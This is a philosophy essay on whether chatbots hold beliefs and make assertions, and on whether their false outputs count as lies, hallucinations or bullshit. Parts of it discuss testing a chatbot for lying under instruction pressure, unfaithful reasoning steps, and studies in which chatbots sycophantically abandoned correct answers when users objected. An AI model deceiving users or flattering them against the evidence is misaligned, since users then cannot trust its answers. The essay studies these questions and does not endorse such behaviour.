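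One method tries to do without labels. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) trained a probe only to give a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, and to be confident about one of them. If *p*<sup>+</sup> is its estimate for the sentence and *p*<sup>−</sup> its estimate for the negation, training reduces the average of

(1 − *p*<sup>+</sup> − *p*<sup>−</sup>)² + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)²

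If the probe gives the Peano sentence 0.02 and its negation 0.98, the first term of the formula is 0 and the second is 0.0004. Swapping the two numbers gives the same total, so the formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". It also doesn't distinguish truth from any other property that a sentence has whenever its negation lacks it. Being believed by most people in the West nearly fits that description, so the probe could track this property instead of truth.

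How a model uses its beliefs would distinguish them from the alternatives. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy walk. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model starts to recommend the newspaper, that representation was functioning as a belief. A representation of what other people think should have less effect on the advice. Tests like this are hard to design in general, because nobody understands a model's overall workings well enough to say what each belief should lead it to do. A deceptive model would also do better with true beliefs, but its outputs would look very different from an honest model's.

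### Does hallucination show that propositions are missing?

*Language Without Propositions* (2026), in the journal *Philosophies*, argues that models make things up because nothing inside them represents propositions as true or false. The article treats unreliable training data as a separate problem, since a model trained only on truths could still combine them into a falsehood, as the bigram model did when it credited Peano with Gödel's theorem. On this view, false outputs aren't mistakes, because the model is indifferent to the world. The article also distinguishes the model from a person who talks without caring about the truth, because such a person could care, while a model has no concept of truth.

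The main argument starts from the premise that hallucination is a failure to produce truths. To produce only truths, a model must represent truth internally, and to do that it must represent propositions, because propositions are the things that are true.

The second step is wrong. The program that added an "S" to each side of an equation preserved truth without representing it. Representing the truth also doesn't guarantee a true output, because liars represent the truth and still say false things. Luke has beliefs with propositional content and still makes mistakes about Peano arithmetic. So a false output alone doesn't show that a model lacks internal representations of propositions.

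The probe results also count against the claim that nothing in a model distinguishes truth from falsehood. *Language Without Propositions* accepts that models represent simple propositions in a form spread across a great many vectors, but objects that they lack separate units for separate propositions. It defines a proposition as a discrete unit that has a truth value, can be changed independently of others, and is linked to a checkable fact. There is evidence that models fail the independence condition. When Nicola De Cao and colleagues (2021) corrected a model that gave Namibia as the capital of Namibia, the model became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia.

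That is a defect in an editing method, and it may reveal something about how models store facts. But requiring beliefs to be separate units is too strict for a theory of belief, because it might imply that people have no beliefs. Nobody can change a single belief in Luke's brain and leave every other one exactly as it was, and his brain presumably doesn't store each belief in a separate place.

The article objects that Chalmers looks for propositions in a model's middle layers, which it claims take shape when developers edit and fine-tune the model after its main training. That claim is mistaken, because the middle layers are part of the network from the start, and Bao and colleagues found truth directions in models that had received only the main training.

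A more serious objection draws on Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if most of them are true by our standards. *Language Without Propositions* argues that models produce too many falsehoods to meet this condition. But the article doesn't measure the rate of falsehoods, which depends on what the models are asked. Chalmers points out that models are consistently right on many questions, which suggests that they have true beliefs. He adds that a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer plausibly has a false belief. Davidson's condition could hold for a model's beliefs about capital cities even if it failed for its beliefs about obscure logicians.

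The proposed remedy is to give each of a large set of basic propositions its own vector, so that changing one doesn't change the others. The article presents this as a research programme, without claiming that it is known to work. One difficulty is that a model must also handle sentences outside that set, which it can only do by combining parts. A system that can combine "Peano" with "proved that arithmetic is incomplete" can produce the false sentence again, whatever it has stored about Gödel.

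A weaker version of the thesis is more plausible. Probes work poorly when a model must combine several steps, and some false outputs may occur because the model never computed which answer was true. *Language Without Propositions* cites a study by Shiqi Chen and colleagues (2024) in which hallucinated outputs were associated with more diffuse patterns of activation. If that is right, models do represent propositions, but some better than others, and hallucinations are more common where the representation is poor.

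### Testing whether a model means it

One way to test for lying is to compare what a model outputs under pressure with what it outputs otherwise. Suppose a chatbot names Gödel whenever a user asks who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, however the user phrases the question. A museum then instructs it to write a brochure that gives Peano as much credit as possible. When a visitor asks the same question, the chatbot answers that Peano proved it.

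Chance has to be ruled out before the change can be called a lie. If the chatbot names Peano in 3 per cent of ordinary conversations and 4 per cent of conversations about the brochure, the museum's instruction may have made no difference. If the second figure is 60 per cent, chance is no longer a good explanation. The test also needs harmless changes of wording for comparison, because some models change their answers even without pressure. Chalmers compares such cases to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, in which a person has no settled belief for her words to contradict.

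A large and reliable gap still has several possible explanations. The model may represent that Gödel wrote the proof but output the opposite. The instruction may have changed what the model represents as true, in which case its answer is wrong but matches its belief at the time. The model may be treating the brochure as a kind of fiction. Or it may have no belief either way and produce whatever text suits each situation.

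A truth probe could help decide between these explanations. If it still classifies the Peano sentence as false while the model produces it, that supports the first explanation, though it also fits the suggestion about fiction. If it classifies the sentence as true, the result is harder to interpret, because Schouten and colleagues found that even irrelevant surrounding text can change a probe's classifications. Researchers would need to show that the classification stays the same under equally long instructions unrelated to Peano. A disagreement between probe and output isn't enough to show insincerity either. Kevin Liu and colleagues (2023), cited by Poulis and colleagues, found such disagreements and reported that probes were often better calibrated than outputs when a model was uncertain.

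Another option is to read the model's own reasoning. Many systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a system might write in one of those steps that Gödel was really responsible. This would be strong evidence if the steps reliably showed how the system reached its answer. Chalmers warns that they often don't, citing experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which models gave false explanations for their answers.

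The chatbot's other behaviour while the pressure lasts would be better evidence. If it is hiding a belief about Gödel, that belief should still guide it in tasks that don't involve the brochure. It might correctly date the proof to 1931 when helping with a timeline, for example, or steer the visitor away from books that name the real author. A chatbot that had come to accept the museum's version would have no reason to steer anyone away from them. If altering the model's representation of who proved the theorem also changed this behaviour, the two results together would be hard to explain without something like a belief.

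## Whether a model can assert what its sentences say

Even if the Peano sentence is false when a chatbot outputs it, the chatbot may not have asserted it. Luke could say "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" to test a microphone or practise his pronunciation, and he would have said something false without claiming it was true. Williams and Bayne (2024) use examples like this in *Chatting with Bots* to show that asserting a sentence takes more than uttering it and understanding it.

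One might say that Luke isn't asserting the sentence because he isn't presenting it as true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it isn't clear what "presenting" means here. If someone refills a wine bottle with vinegar and leaves the label on, the label still presents the contents as wine in a weak sense, though nobody is now claiming that they are. A chatbot's output clearly presents things as true in this weak sense, so the dispute is about what else assertion requires.

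### Four accounts of assertion

On one account, to assert something is to express a belief in it. Frege called an assertion the outward sign of a judgment. Liars assert things they don't believe, so a speaker needn't have the belief, but she plausibly must be able to believe or disbelieve what she says. Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that a machine makes assertions only in an impoverished sense, because the ordinary concept involves deciding whether to say what one believes. Grice's followers add that a speaker must have a communicative intention.

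Commitment theorists focus more on what follows an assertion. Someone who asserts that Peano proved incompleteness can't consistently deny it later, and if anyone challenges her, she has to give a reason or take it back. *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* explains the commitment to truth as an obligation to ensure that what one says is true. A speaker can have this obligation without believing what she says, but she must be capable of having obligations.

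Timothy Williamson holds that assertion is defined by a rule, as a game is, and that the rule is to assert only what one knows. Luke broke this rule, because nobody can know a falsehood, but he still made an assertion, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. Other philosophers propose that one should assert only what is true, what one has good reason to believe, or simply what one believes. Luke kept the last of these rules. On any version, the rule must apply to the speaker, and philosophers disagree about whether that means understanding it, intending to follow it, or something else.

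On Robert Stalnaker's account, to assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground, which is roughly what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. Suppose Luke and his friend agree that one person proved arithmetic incomplete but leave open whether it was Peano, Gödel or Bertrand Russell. Luke then says it was Peano. *C* is the set of open possibilities, and *p* is the set of possibilities in which Luke's sentence is true. If his friend accepts the sentence, *C* shrinks to *C* ∩ *p*, which leaves only Peano and rules out Gödel, who actually proved it.

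A speaker who makes such proposals has to keep track of what her audience takes for granted. Assertion requires a proposal because other events can also change the common ground. In Stalnaker's example, if a goat walks into the room, everyone present will take it for granted that there is a goat in the room, but the goat hasn't asserted anything.

A chatbot might meet the requirements of one account of assertion but not another, so anyone who says that chatbots do or don't make assertions should say which account they mean.

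### Reasons to think that chatbots make assertions

Williams and Bayne give three reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously. One is that chatbots are arguably meant, in part, to inform people. People keep using them because their outputs are informative often enough, and many philosophers hold that assertion aims at truth. This reason is weak by itself, since railway timetables are also meant to inform people but don't assert anything.

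Another reason is that chatbots appear to ask questions, give warnings, quote people and pretend, as well as assert. If a user requests a short story in which Peano proves Gödel's theorem before Gödel does, nobody will object to the sentence about Peano. The same sentence counts as a hallucination in reply to a question about the history of logic. Williams and Bayne point out that people who worry about hallucination presuppose that some outputs present things as facts and others don't. Novels and textbooks differ in this way too, but their authors choose between fact and fiction, whereas a chatbot adjusts its output to the user's choice.

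The third reason is that chatbots, unlike thermometers and recorded announcements, often defend an answer, explain it, avoid contradicting it and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They then apply principles that connect these achievements with states of mind. For example, something that answers questions has knowledge, and therefore beliefs, and something that acts has intentions. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, though they take no position on whether it is conscious. If they are right, a chatbot that outputs the Peano sentence when a user asks who proved incompleteness has answered wrongly and asserted something false.

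The argument depends heavily on its starting point. People also say that a calculator gave the wrong answer, and Stone and Stojnić note that people say "the test found" or "a search found" without thinking that a test or a search has a mind. Cappelen and Dever reply that talk about ChatGPT isn't loose talk. Someone who says at two minutes past three that it is three o'clock will usually back down if a listener insists on precision, but Cappelen and Dever argue that talk of ChatGPT's understanding doesn't follow this pattern. People probably vary, since some users who say that a chatbot understood them will add, if pressed, that it didn't really. Even if everyone means it literally, they could all be mistaken.

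Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they criticise bad arguments on the other side, such as the common one that ChatGPT is "just autocomplete". It may well be a system for completing text, but it could be other things too, as Michael Jordan is more than *just* a basketball player. A more careful sceptic might claim that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. They reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, she has explained the model's understanding rather than shown that it has none. If it doesn't, she has assumed what she set out to prove. This is fair, but a sceptic can also accuse someone who begins with the observation that ChatGPT understands questions of assuming the conclusion.

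They also warn against treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. So although the Peano sentence is false, as Luke's message was, that is no evidence that the chatbot didn't assert it.

In their earlier book, Cappelen and Dever suggested that current theories of assertion are too closely tied to humans and that a more abstract theory would cover machines. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever neither develop such a theory nor show that it would be better than existing ones.

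### Standing by an answer

If assertion is a matter of commitment, it matters how a chatbot responds to a challenge. In July 2024, Paul Piwek asked two chatbots to multiply large numbers and then disputed their results. Gemini always conceded that he was right, even when he clearly wasn't. GPT-4o kept saying it would recompute to make sure. In *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, Piwek (2024) calls both responses appropriate for a machine but unlike those of a speaker who cares about what she has contributed. Stone and Stojnić cite similar findings by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2024) that chatbots frequently gave up correct answers when users challenged them.

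Withdrawing a claim is evidence of commitment only if the speaker does it selectively. Suppose a chatbot outputs the Peano sentence and switches to Gödel when the user objects. If it switches just as readily from Gödel to Peano when another user objects, it is following the user rather than the evidence. These findings concern older models, but anyone can repeat the test on a newer one. A chatbot that gave up the Peano sentence but stuck to Gödel when users objected would be behaving as commitment theorists expect an asserter to.

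Piwek would require more than this, because he thinks speaking requires caring about how other people assess one's contributions. Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws a similar conclusion from Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. On that theory, a communicative agent can reflect on the norms that guide her and change what she does as a result, whereas a chatbot only adapts to users' input.

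It is also hard to say who or what has the commitment. Luke's friend can confront him next week about the message, but a new conversation with a chatbot may begin with no record of the old one. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to belong to the chatbot itself. He thinks we must therefore either deny that chatbots speak at all or broaden the notion of responsibility to cover them.

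### Understanding and intention

Many objections to the idea that chatbots can assert things concern what goes on inside the system. According to one, a system that has only processed text can't understand words like "red" or "feathery", so it can't use them to assert anything. Williams and Bayne reply that understanding comes in degrees. Blind people partly grasp "red", and grasping mathematical concepts seems to depend mainly on knowing what follows from what. The Peano sentence is a good example for them, because no one's understanding of incompleteness comes from seeing or touching it.

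Another objection is that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions. Williams and Bayne argue from experiments with truth probes that models probably have states somewhat like beliefs. For intentions, they cite Eric Todd and colleagues (2023), who found internal states that appear to represent a task, such as translating English into Spanish or finding the opposite of a word. When the researchers added or removed such a state, the model started or stopped doing the task, across a wide range of texts. A state that leads a system to do something is a little like an intention. But someone can intend to produce opposites without intending to tell anyone anything, as Luke might while playing a word game by himself.

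### Can a model intend to change someone's mind?

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that models can't have intentions about beliefs, which a speaker needs on Grice's account. He doesn't deny that models have other intentions. He starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn what causes what purely from data about which things occur together.

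Tiehen takes an example from church records in Murcia, Spain, covering 1600 to 1836. In the month after the church prayed for rain, the daily chance of rain was 71 per cent higher than at other times. The economists who studied the records don't think the prayers worked. Droughts led people to pray, and droughts there also tended to end in rain. Pearl writes *P*(rain | prayer) for the probability of rain when one observes that people have prayed, and *P*(rain | do(prayer)) for its probability when someone intervenes to make them pray.

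Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose there is a drought half the time, the church prays during droughts and at no other time, and the daily chance of rain is 12 per cent after a drought and 7 per cent otherwise. Then *P*(rain | prayer) is 0.12, which is 71 per cent higher than 0.07. But if a bishop ordered prayers all year round, there would be just as many droughts as before, so

*P*(rain | do(prayer)) = ½ × 0.12 + ½ × 0.07 = 0.095

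This is the same as the overall chance of rain, so the bishop's order would not make rain more likely. If prayer did cause the rain, *P*(rain | do(prayer)) would be 0.12, and the records would look the same. Pearl concludes that to tell the two hypotheses apart, a system must start with assumptions about causes that it didn't get from the data.

Tiehen says that standard language models have no such assumptions, so they can't understand causation. He argues that understanding minds means having a theory of what causes mental states and what they cause, for instance that bodily damage causes pain and that beliefs and desires combine to cause actions. A system that doesn't understand causation can't understand this theory, so it has no concept of belief. On the Gricean analysis he discusses, a speaker who asserts that it is raining must intend to cause a belief in her audience. A system without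 the concepts of cause and belief can't have that intention.

The first step is doubtful because the church records list only prayers and rainy days, while a model's training text also includes explanations of such patterns and reports of experiments. People can learn from a book that prayer doesn't bring rain without studying the weather themselves. Tiehen could reply that a reader must already understand what a cause is to learn this way. That may be so, but the Murcia example doesn't show it, because it concerns what one can infer from facts about prayer and rain, not what one can learn from people who discuss them. Developers also train models on the results of running programs the models have written, which is closer to intervening than to observing.

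Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim is controversial and assumes it to see what follows. He also accepts that the same argument implies models can't grasp how ordinary objects behave when they fall or collide. Models do fairly well on tests where they must predict what someone with a false belief will do, and Tiehen replies that they must do this by a different mechanism than people use. Williams and Bayne cite studies in which small changes to such tests made models fail. This gives him some support, though those studies examined models from 2024 and earlier.

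Even if Tiehen is right about models, his argument may also rule out some assertions that humans seem to make. Children under three arguably can't represent other people's beliefs, but they do seem to tell people things. Williams and Bayne also cite evidence that adults in conversation usually rely on much cruder methods than working out each other's beliefs and intentions.

### What a false answer costs the speaker

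According to Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025), an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it.

Butlin and Viebahn think that a model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement, because the function of its outputs is at most to be probable. Suppose such a model receives the words "In 1931, Peano proved that" and continues "arithmetic is incomplete". If that is the most likely continuation, the model has done what its training selected it to do. If developers then tune the model for correctness, its outputs may acquire the function of being true, and the same continuation would then be a failure. Grindrod's use of Millikan's theory suggests that this requirement may be easier to meet, since on that theory a declarative sentence inherits its function from earlier sentences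 of its kind. But Butlin and Viebahn could answer that the system that produced a sentence doesn't gain a function just because the sentence has one.

Butlin and Viebahn divide the second requirement into three conditions, which Williams and Bayne set out. People must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to their judgments, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make a chatbot sensitive to their judgments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for any current system, because that would probably require the system to be conscious or to care about something.

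They defend the last condition with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its reliability and it responds to their reports, but it still doesn't seem to assert anything, and it would be odd to say they were sanctioning it.

Training does not by itself sanction a model. When raters mark down answers that credit Peano with Gödel's theorem, the optimisation procedure adjusts the network so that such answers become less likely. The penalty would be bad for the model only if the model cared about its scores or about staying as it was, and the adjustment happens in the same way whether it cares or not. Training is therefore more like breeding dogs that don't bite than like punishing a dog for biting, which works because the dog dislikes the punishment.

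The penalties also come from the wrong people, since Butlin and Viebahn hold that an asserter must be open to sanction by those it interacts with. A user who catches the mistake about Peano usually can't adjust the network. She can stop trusting the chatbot and cancel her subscription, but that harms the company and doesn't obviously harm the chatbot.

So training doesn't meet the condition, but the condition may be too strict. Suppose Luke is dying and no longer cares what anyone thinks of him. If he tells his nurse that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, he has surely asserted it, even though losing credibility wouldn't harm him. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that Luke still has other interests. That would exclude the thermometer, which has no interests, but it is less clear why an asserter should need interests unrelated to its credibility.

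The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* gives one reason to want more than this, which is that people who assert something in public should stake some of their reputation on it. This explains why readers should give more weight to a claim when the speaker has something to lose, but an anonymous writer who risks almost nothing can still make a false claim.

### Respect between speakers

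Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that arguments about belief and intention don't address the main issue. A defender of chatbots could admit that chatbots have neither, call their outputs "quasi-assertions", and say that people learn from them in the same way as from each other. If a computer makes an airport announcement that a member of staff used to make, passengers seem to learn the same thing in the same way. Almotahari therefore looks for what is different about how knowledge passes from one person to another, and thinks it is respect.

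He adapts the notion from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. To respect something in this sense is to be disposed to weigh it properly when deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. A boxer, for example, can respect his opponent's left hook. A speaker has *discursive* respect for someone if she gives proper weight to what that person wants from the conversation. If a pupil asks Luke's logic teacher who proved incompleteness, she takes care to answer him correctly.

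A partner in a joint project who is shown respect owes respect in return, because someone who benefits from a partner's consideration and shows none is free riding. So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them respect. Almotahari holds that users don't owe current models respect. It follows that current models don't have discursive respect and aren't cooperative speakers. He also holds that to assert anything, one must be able to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do, and he concludes that current models can't make assertions.

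On this account, a liar can still assert things, because she is able to cooperate even when she doesn't. But someone could be so callous that he had never respected anyone and never could. If he testified falsely under oath, a court would convict him of perjury and reject the defence that he was incapable of assertion. Almotahari allows that other people may use "assertion" more broadly, and this case suggests that ordinary speakers do.

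It is also questionable to infer what a chatbot is like from what users owe it. Users may owe it nothing because nothing is good or bad for it, even if it gives weight to their goals. Almotahari says that free riding can be unfair without interfering with anyone's goals, but presumably it still has to be unfair *to* someone. He could reply that discursive respect essentially gives whoever has it a moral status, so a disposition without this status wouldn't be discursive respect. But then it is unclear why the status matters to how people acquire knowledge. Passengers learn from the airport announcement because something ensured that it was accurate, and they would learn just as much whether or not ignoring the announcement would wrong that thing.

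### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne think the arguments on both sides are too strong to dismiss. They reject the proposals that chatbots only speak for other people and that users only pretend to converse with them. They instead compare chatbots to children learning to talk. A child who can take a few hesitant steps is neither quite a walker nor a non-walker. Similarly, a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today seems to be doing roughly what her older brother does when he says he went to the zoo. But she may only partly understand her words, and she isn't sensitive to her reputation the way an adult is. Williams and Bayne call children at this stage proto-asserters.

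They think chatbots are proto-asserters too, though not in the same way as toddlers. On their view, the objections mostly show that chatbots only partly have the relevant features. Chatbots partly understand many words, probably have states somewhat like beliefs, may be sensitive to what their audience needs to know, and largely conform to the norms of assertion. Chatbots also meet two of Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions for sanctions, perhaps better than toddlers do.

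Williams and Bayne don't count the self-cleaning thermometer as a proto-asserter, although it also meets those two conditions, because it lacks nearly everything else an asserter has. It can't defend or explain its readings, switch between stating and pretending, or understand what the readings mean. They think that if engineers gave it all these abilities, it would be less obvious that it wasn't even a proto-asserter.

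Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object to the idea of partial speech acts on the grounds that promising, betting and asserting aren't matters of degree. But Williams and Bayne doubt that a child goes from asserting nothing to asserting things fully at a single moment.

But even if the abilities develop gradually, assertion itself may not. Learner drivers improve gradually, but even a very good learner isn't partly licensed. If asserting is mainly a matter of what a speaker can do, as the belief and common-ground accounts suggest, then partial abilities could make a chatbot a partial asserter. If it is mainly a matter of having a certain standing with other people, as the commitment account suggests, then partial abilities don't automatically bring partial standing. Standing can also come in degrees, since people hold older children more responsible for what they say than younger ones. But this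 depends on a practice of treating children differently as they grow up, and there is no settled practice of this kind for chatbots.

### Is it bullshit?

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's outputs are bullshit, and that the term describes its errors better than "hallucination" or "lie". They take the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from hard bullshit, in which the speaker also tries to mislead people about his aims. They think ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and may also produce hard bullshit if it has intentions.

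Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024), in *The BS-Meter*, mention frequent complaints that chatbots produce "slop" or "bullshit". Schlangen (2025) takes "bullshit" to mean disregard for truth.

Accusing the chatbot itself of bullshitting seems to presuppose that it makes claims. Frankfurt's bullshitter is a speaker who could have cared about the truth and doesn't. The ants don't care about the truth either, but nobody would call their trail bullshit. A critic can exclude the ants by requiring a speaker who puts something forward as true, but she then concedes that the chatbot does this. Hard bullshit also requires the speaker to have aims, because it involves trying to mislead people about them. Anyone who accuses ChatGPT of hard bullshit has therefore accepted much of what Cappelen and Dever say about it.

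The critic can avoid this by applying the word "bullshit" to the text rather than the system. Trevisan and colleagues describe an instrument for detecting sloppy language, which a critic could use on a text without settling whether anyone asserted it. On this reading, chatbot output is bullshit because it looks like a series of claims but comes from a process that is insensitive to whether they are true. For this to hold, the sentences must be meaningful and readers must tend to take them as claims, but the model need not have claimed anything.

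Whether the process is insensitive to truth is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models. A model that has only learned to continue text fits that description better than one that developers have tuned for correctness, because the tuned model's outputs may have the function of being true. The description also fits badly if models have internal states that track truth and affect what they output.

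The charge of bullshit applies equally to true and false outputs, since a bullshitter can happen to be right. If a chatbot's indifference to truth makes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" bullshit, then "Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is also bullshit when the same chatbot outputs it. But a student would lose a mark only for copying the first sentence into her exam.

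## Who makes the claim if the model does not

A student who copies "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" from a chatbot into her exam has asserted it. If the model didn't assert it, it isn't obvious that anyone did before her. Perhaps the company that runs the chatbot was speaking through it. Perhaps the student was only playing along with the pretence that someone was answering her question. Or the sentence may be like a wrong reading on a thermometer, which can mislead people without anyone having claimed anything.

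### Speaking through a machine

Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that people can speak through machines. In his example, which Williams and Bayne retell, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. The girl speaks, but the request is her father's because he is responsible for what she says. Nickel thinks that a person or a company is likewise responsible for a machine's words, or else nobody is. An assertion that someone makes through another speaker or a device is called a proxy assertion.

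On this account, a conversation with a chatbot could contain real assertions even if the chatbot has no beliefs, no intentions and nothing to lose. But someone has to make them. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel (2022) discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system outputs. If the system produces a notice that a driver was speeding, the department has in effect told her so.

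In such a case, the department is committed even to a falsehood that nobody foresaw. If the driver's car was at a garage all day, the department can't excuse itself by pointing out that no officer expected the mistake, because it endorsed the outputs in advance. People also vouch for things they have never read. If Luke's logic teacher tells the class that everything in the new textbook is correct, she has committed herself to the Peano sentence on page 90.

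The account faces a problem when nobody has endorsed the output. Companies that offer general-purpose chatbots usually warn users that answers may be wrong, which is close to the opposite of an endorsement. Williams and Bayne add that in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, it is unclear whom the chatbot speaks for. Someone chose the words in a recording of "Please mind the gap", and when Siri, Apple's voice assistant, reads out a text from the user's brother, the brother chose the words, but nobody chose the words of the Peano sentence.

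In a passage that Löhr quotes, Green and Michel hold that text-generating systems speak on behalf of the engineers who designed them. This is hard to believe of a general-purpose chatbot. If it names Gödel in 97 conversations and Peano in three, then on this view its engineers would be telling different people contradictory things, even though they may all know the right answer is Gödel.

The student isn't a good candidate either, because she would be telling herself the answer to her own question. But if Luke asks a chatbot to write to his friend about the history of logic, and sends the result unread, and it says that Peano proved incompleteness, then Luke has told his friend that Peano proved incompleteness. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions of their own.

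Butlin and Viebahn also distinguish two kinds of proxy, and Williams and Bayne use the distinction to pose a dilemma. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit, while a spokesperson who is free to choose her words makes assertions herself, about what her employer believes. If a chatbot is a conduit, it is like a talking clock, and this comparison leaves out most of what made chatbots look like speakers. If it is like the spokesperson, it needs the same abilities as any other asserter, so calling it a proxy no longer avoids the question of whether it has them.

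The dilemma isn't decisive, because a proxy could have a lot of freedom without asserting anything. A shop that lets a program set its prices is offering its goods at those prices, although no person chose them and the program makes no claims about what the owner wants. The shop has agreed in advance to honor the prices the program sets. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot typically hasn't agreed to stand by what the chatbot produces, and this is the more serious objection to the proxy account.

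### Nobody to complain to

Löhr thinks the proxy account works for shopping. If someone orders chocolate through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and receives socks, Amazon owes them an apology. But he thinks the account fails for most of what a more advanced assistant would output.

Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, which keeps learning in its owner's home. Amazon warns in the manual that the device will need about a year to adapt to her. One evening it gives her a film's start time as 8 pm, but that is the time in Hong Kong, and she is in Amsterdam. When she objects, it outputs a promise to be more careful. Löhr argues that Amazon isn't responsible for the mistake. Nobody at Amazon could predict or control it, and the device isn't defective, because making mistakes while it learns is part of how it works. Amazon would be responsible if the device produced racist remarks, or if it still got simple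 things wrong long after it should have learned.

But an assertion normally makes the speaker answerable to the person he is talking to. If Luke tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, he is responsible to that friend, not to the public at large, for the truth of what he said. A drunk driver, by contrast, is accountable to the whole community. When Alexa 2.0 gives its owner the wrong time, she expects someone to answer to her for it, but no one can. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

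Because of this gap, he thinks we must either deny that chatbots speak or widen our notion of responsibility. He prefers to widen it because he thinks we would otherwise have no language to describe what a chatbot does.

The example gives good reason to think that Amazon hasn't asserted that the film starts at 8 pm, since its manual told the owner not to rely on the device yet. It doesn't follow that the device has asserted it. Löhr rejects the option that nobody has, but that option is less mysterious than he suggests. If a sentence can be false although nobody has asserted it, we can say that the output was false and misled the owner, and we don't need new words for that.

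It is also unclear what the owner would gain from a wider notion of responsibility. A chatbot can output an apology whether or not it has made a mistake, as Piwek found when Gemini gave way to objections that were plainly wrong. She would benefit if the chatbot kept a record of its answers and notified her when one turned out to be false. But Amazon would have to build that feature, and if it didn't, her complaint would be with Amazon.

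### Playing along

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from the view that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless. Mallory argues that the many people who read them as meaningful are usually engaged in make-believe rather than deluded.

Mallory relies on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, on which something is fictional if the participants in a game are supposed to imagine it. Props are the objects that determine what they should imagine. An actor playing Brutus can stab Caesar with a banana, and it doesn't matter what the farmer who grew the banana had in mind. Walton thought that even natural cracks in a rock could work as a story if they happened to spell out "Once upon a time there were three bears". Mallory treats a chatbot's text as a prop of this kind, so the text needs no intention behind it.

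Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in its role as a therapist called DOCTOR. The secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if she had believed she was talking to an artificial person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. He compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies while knowing that nobody has died.

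It is false that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, but it is "true in the fiction" of Conan Doyle's stories. For Walton, this means only that readers are supposed to imagine it, and it isn't a second kind of truth. On Mallory's account, when the student reads the Peano sentence, it is true in the fiction that someone has *told* her that Peano proved incompleteness, but it needn't be true in the fiction that he did. Real things can appear in a fiction with their real properties, so Holmes lives near Regent's Park because Baker Street is near it. The student's game can likewise be about the real Peano, and then the real history of logic makes the imaginary speaker's claim false. If she had asked for a short story instead, it could be true in the fiction that Peano proved incompleteness.

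A user can learn from such a game because people sometimes play along to find out about something outside it. Someone told that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Similarly, Mallory thinks that "Siri says the film is on at 8 pm" is literally false, because Siri doesn't say anything, but a listener who wants to know when the film starts can drop the pretence that Siri speaks and keep the time. Whether she has learned anything depends on how the system works, since players can also treat a Ouija board's messages as answers but can't learn a film's start time from them.

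Mallory considers only two possibilities, that users believe they are dealing with a speaker or that they make-believe it. Passengers can read a departure board without doing either. The student can read a chatbot's output the same way if its words have their ordinary meanings because of where the model got them. Mallory's account is more plausible for companion chatbots and role play than for a question about the history of logic.

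It also gives an odd result for readers who don't know that a machine wrote the text. Mallory accepts that someone who argues with a bot on Twitter, thinking it is a person, isn't playing a game. Suppose the student finds the Peano sentence on a website without knowing that a model wrote it. She isn't pretending anything, so on Mallory's view there is no game in which the sentence could be false, and outside a game it is meaningless. Yet she is the reader most likely to form a false belief about Peano. Mallory can say that the student is mistaken about what kind of text she is reading, but the sentence has also misled her about Peano.

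Williams and Bayne object that make-believe treats chatbots too much like simple machines. Mallory admits that he sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. He compares progress in chatbots to progress in video games, where modern characters are more convincing than Pac-Man but no more real. Williams and Bayne's objection is strong only if models have internal states resembling beliefs, because chatbots would then differ from simple machines in more than presentation.

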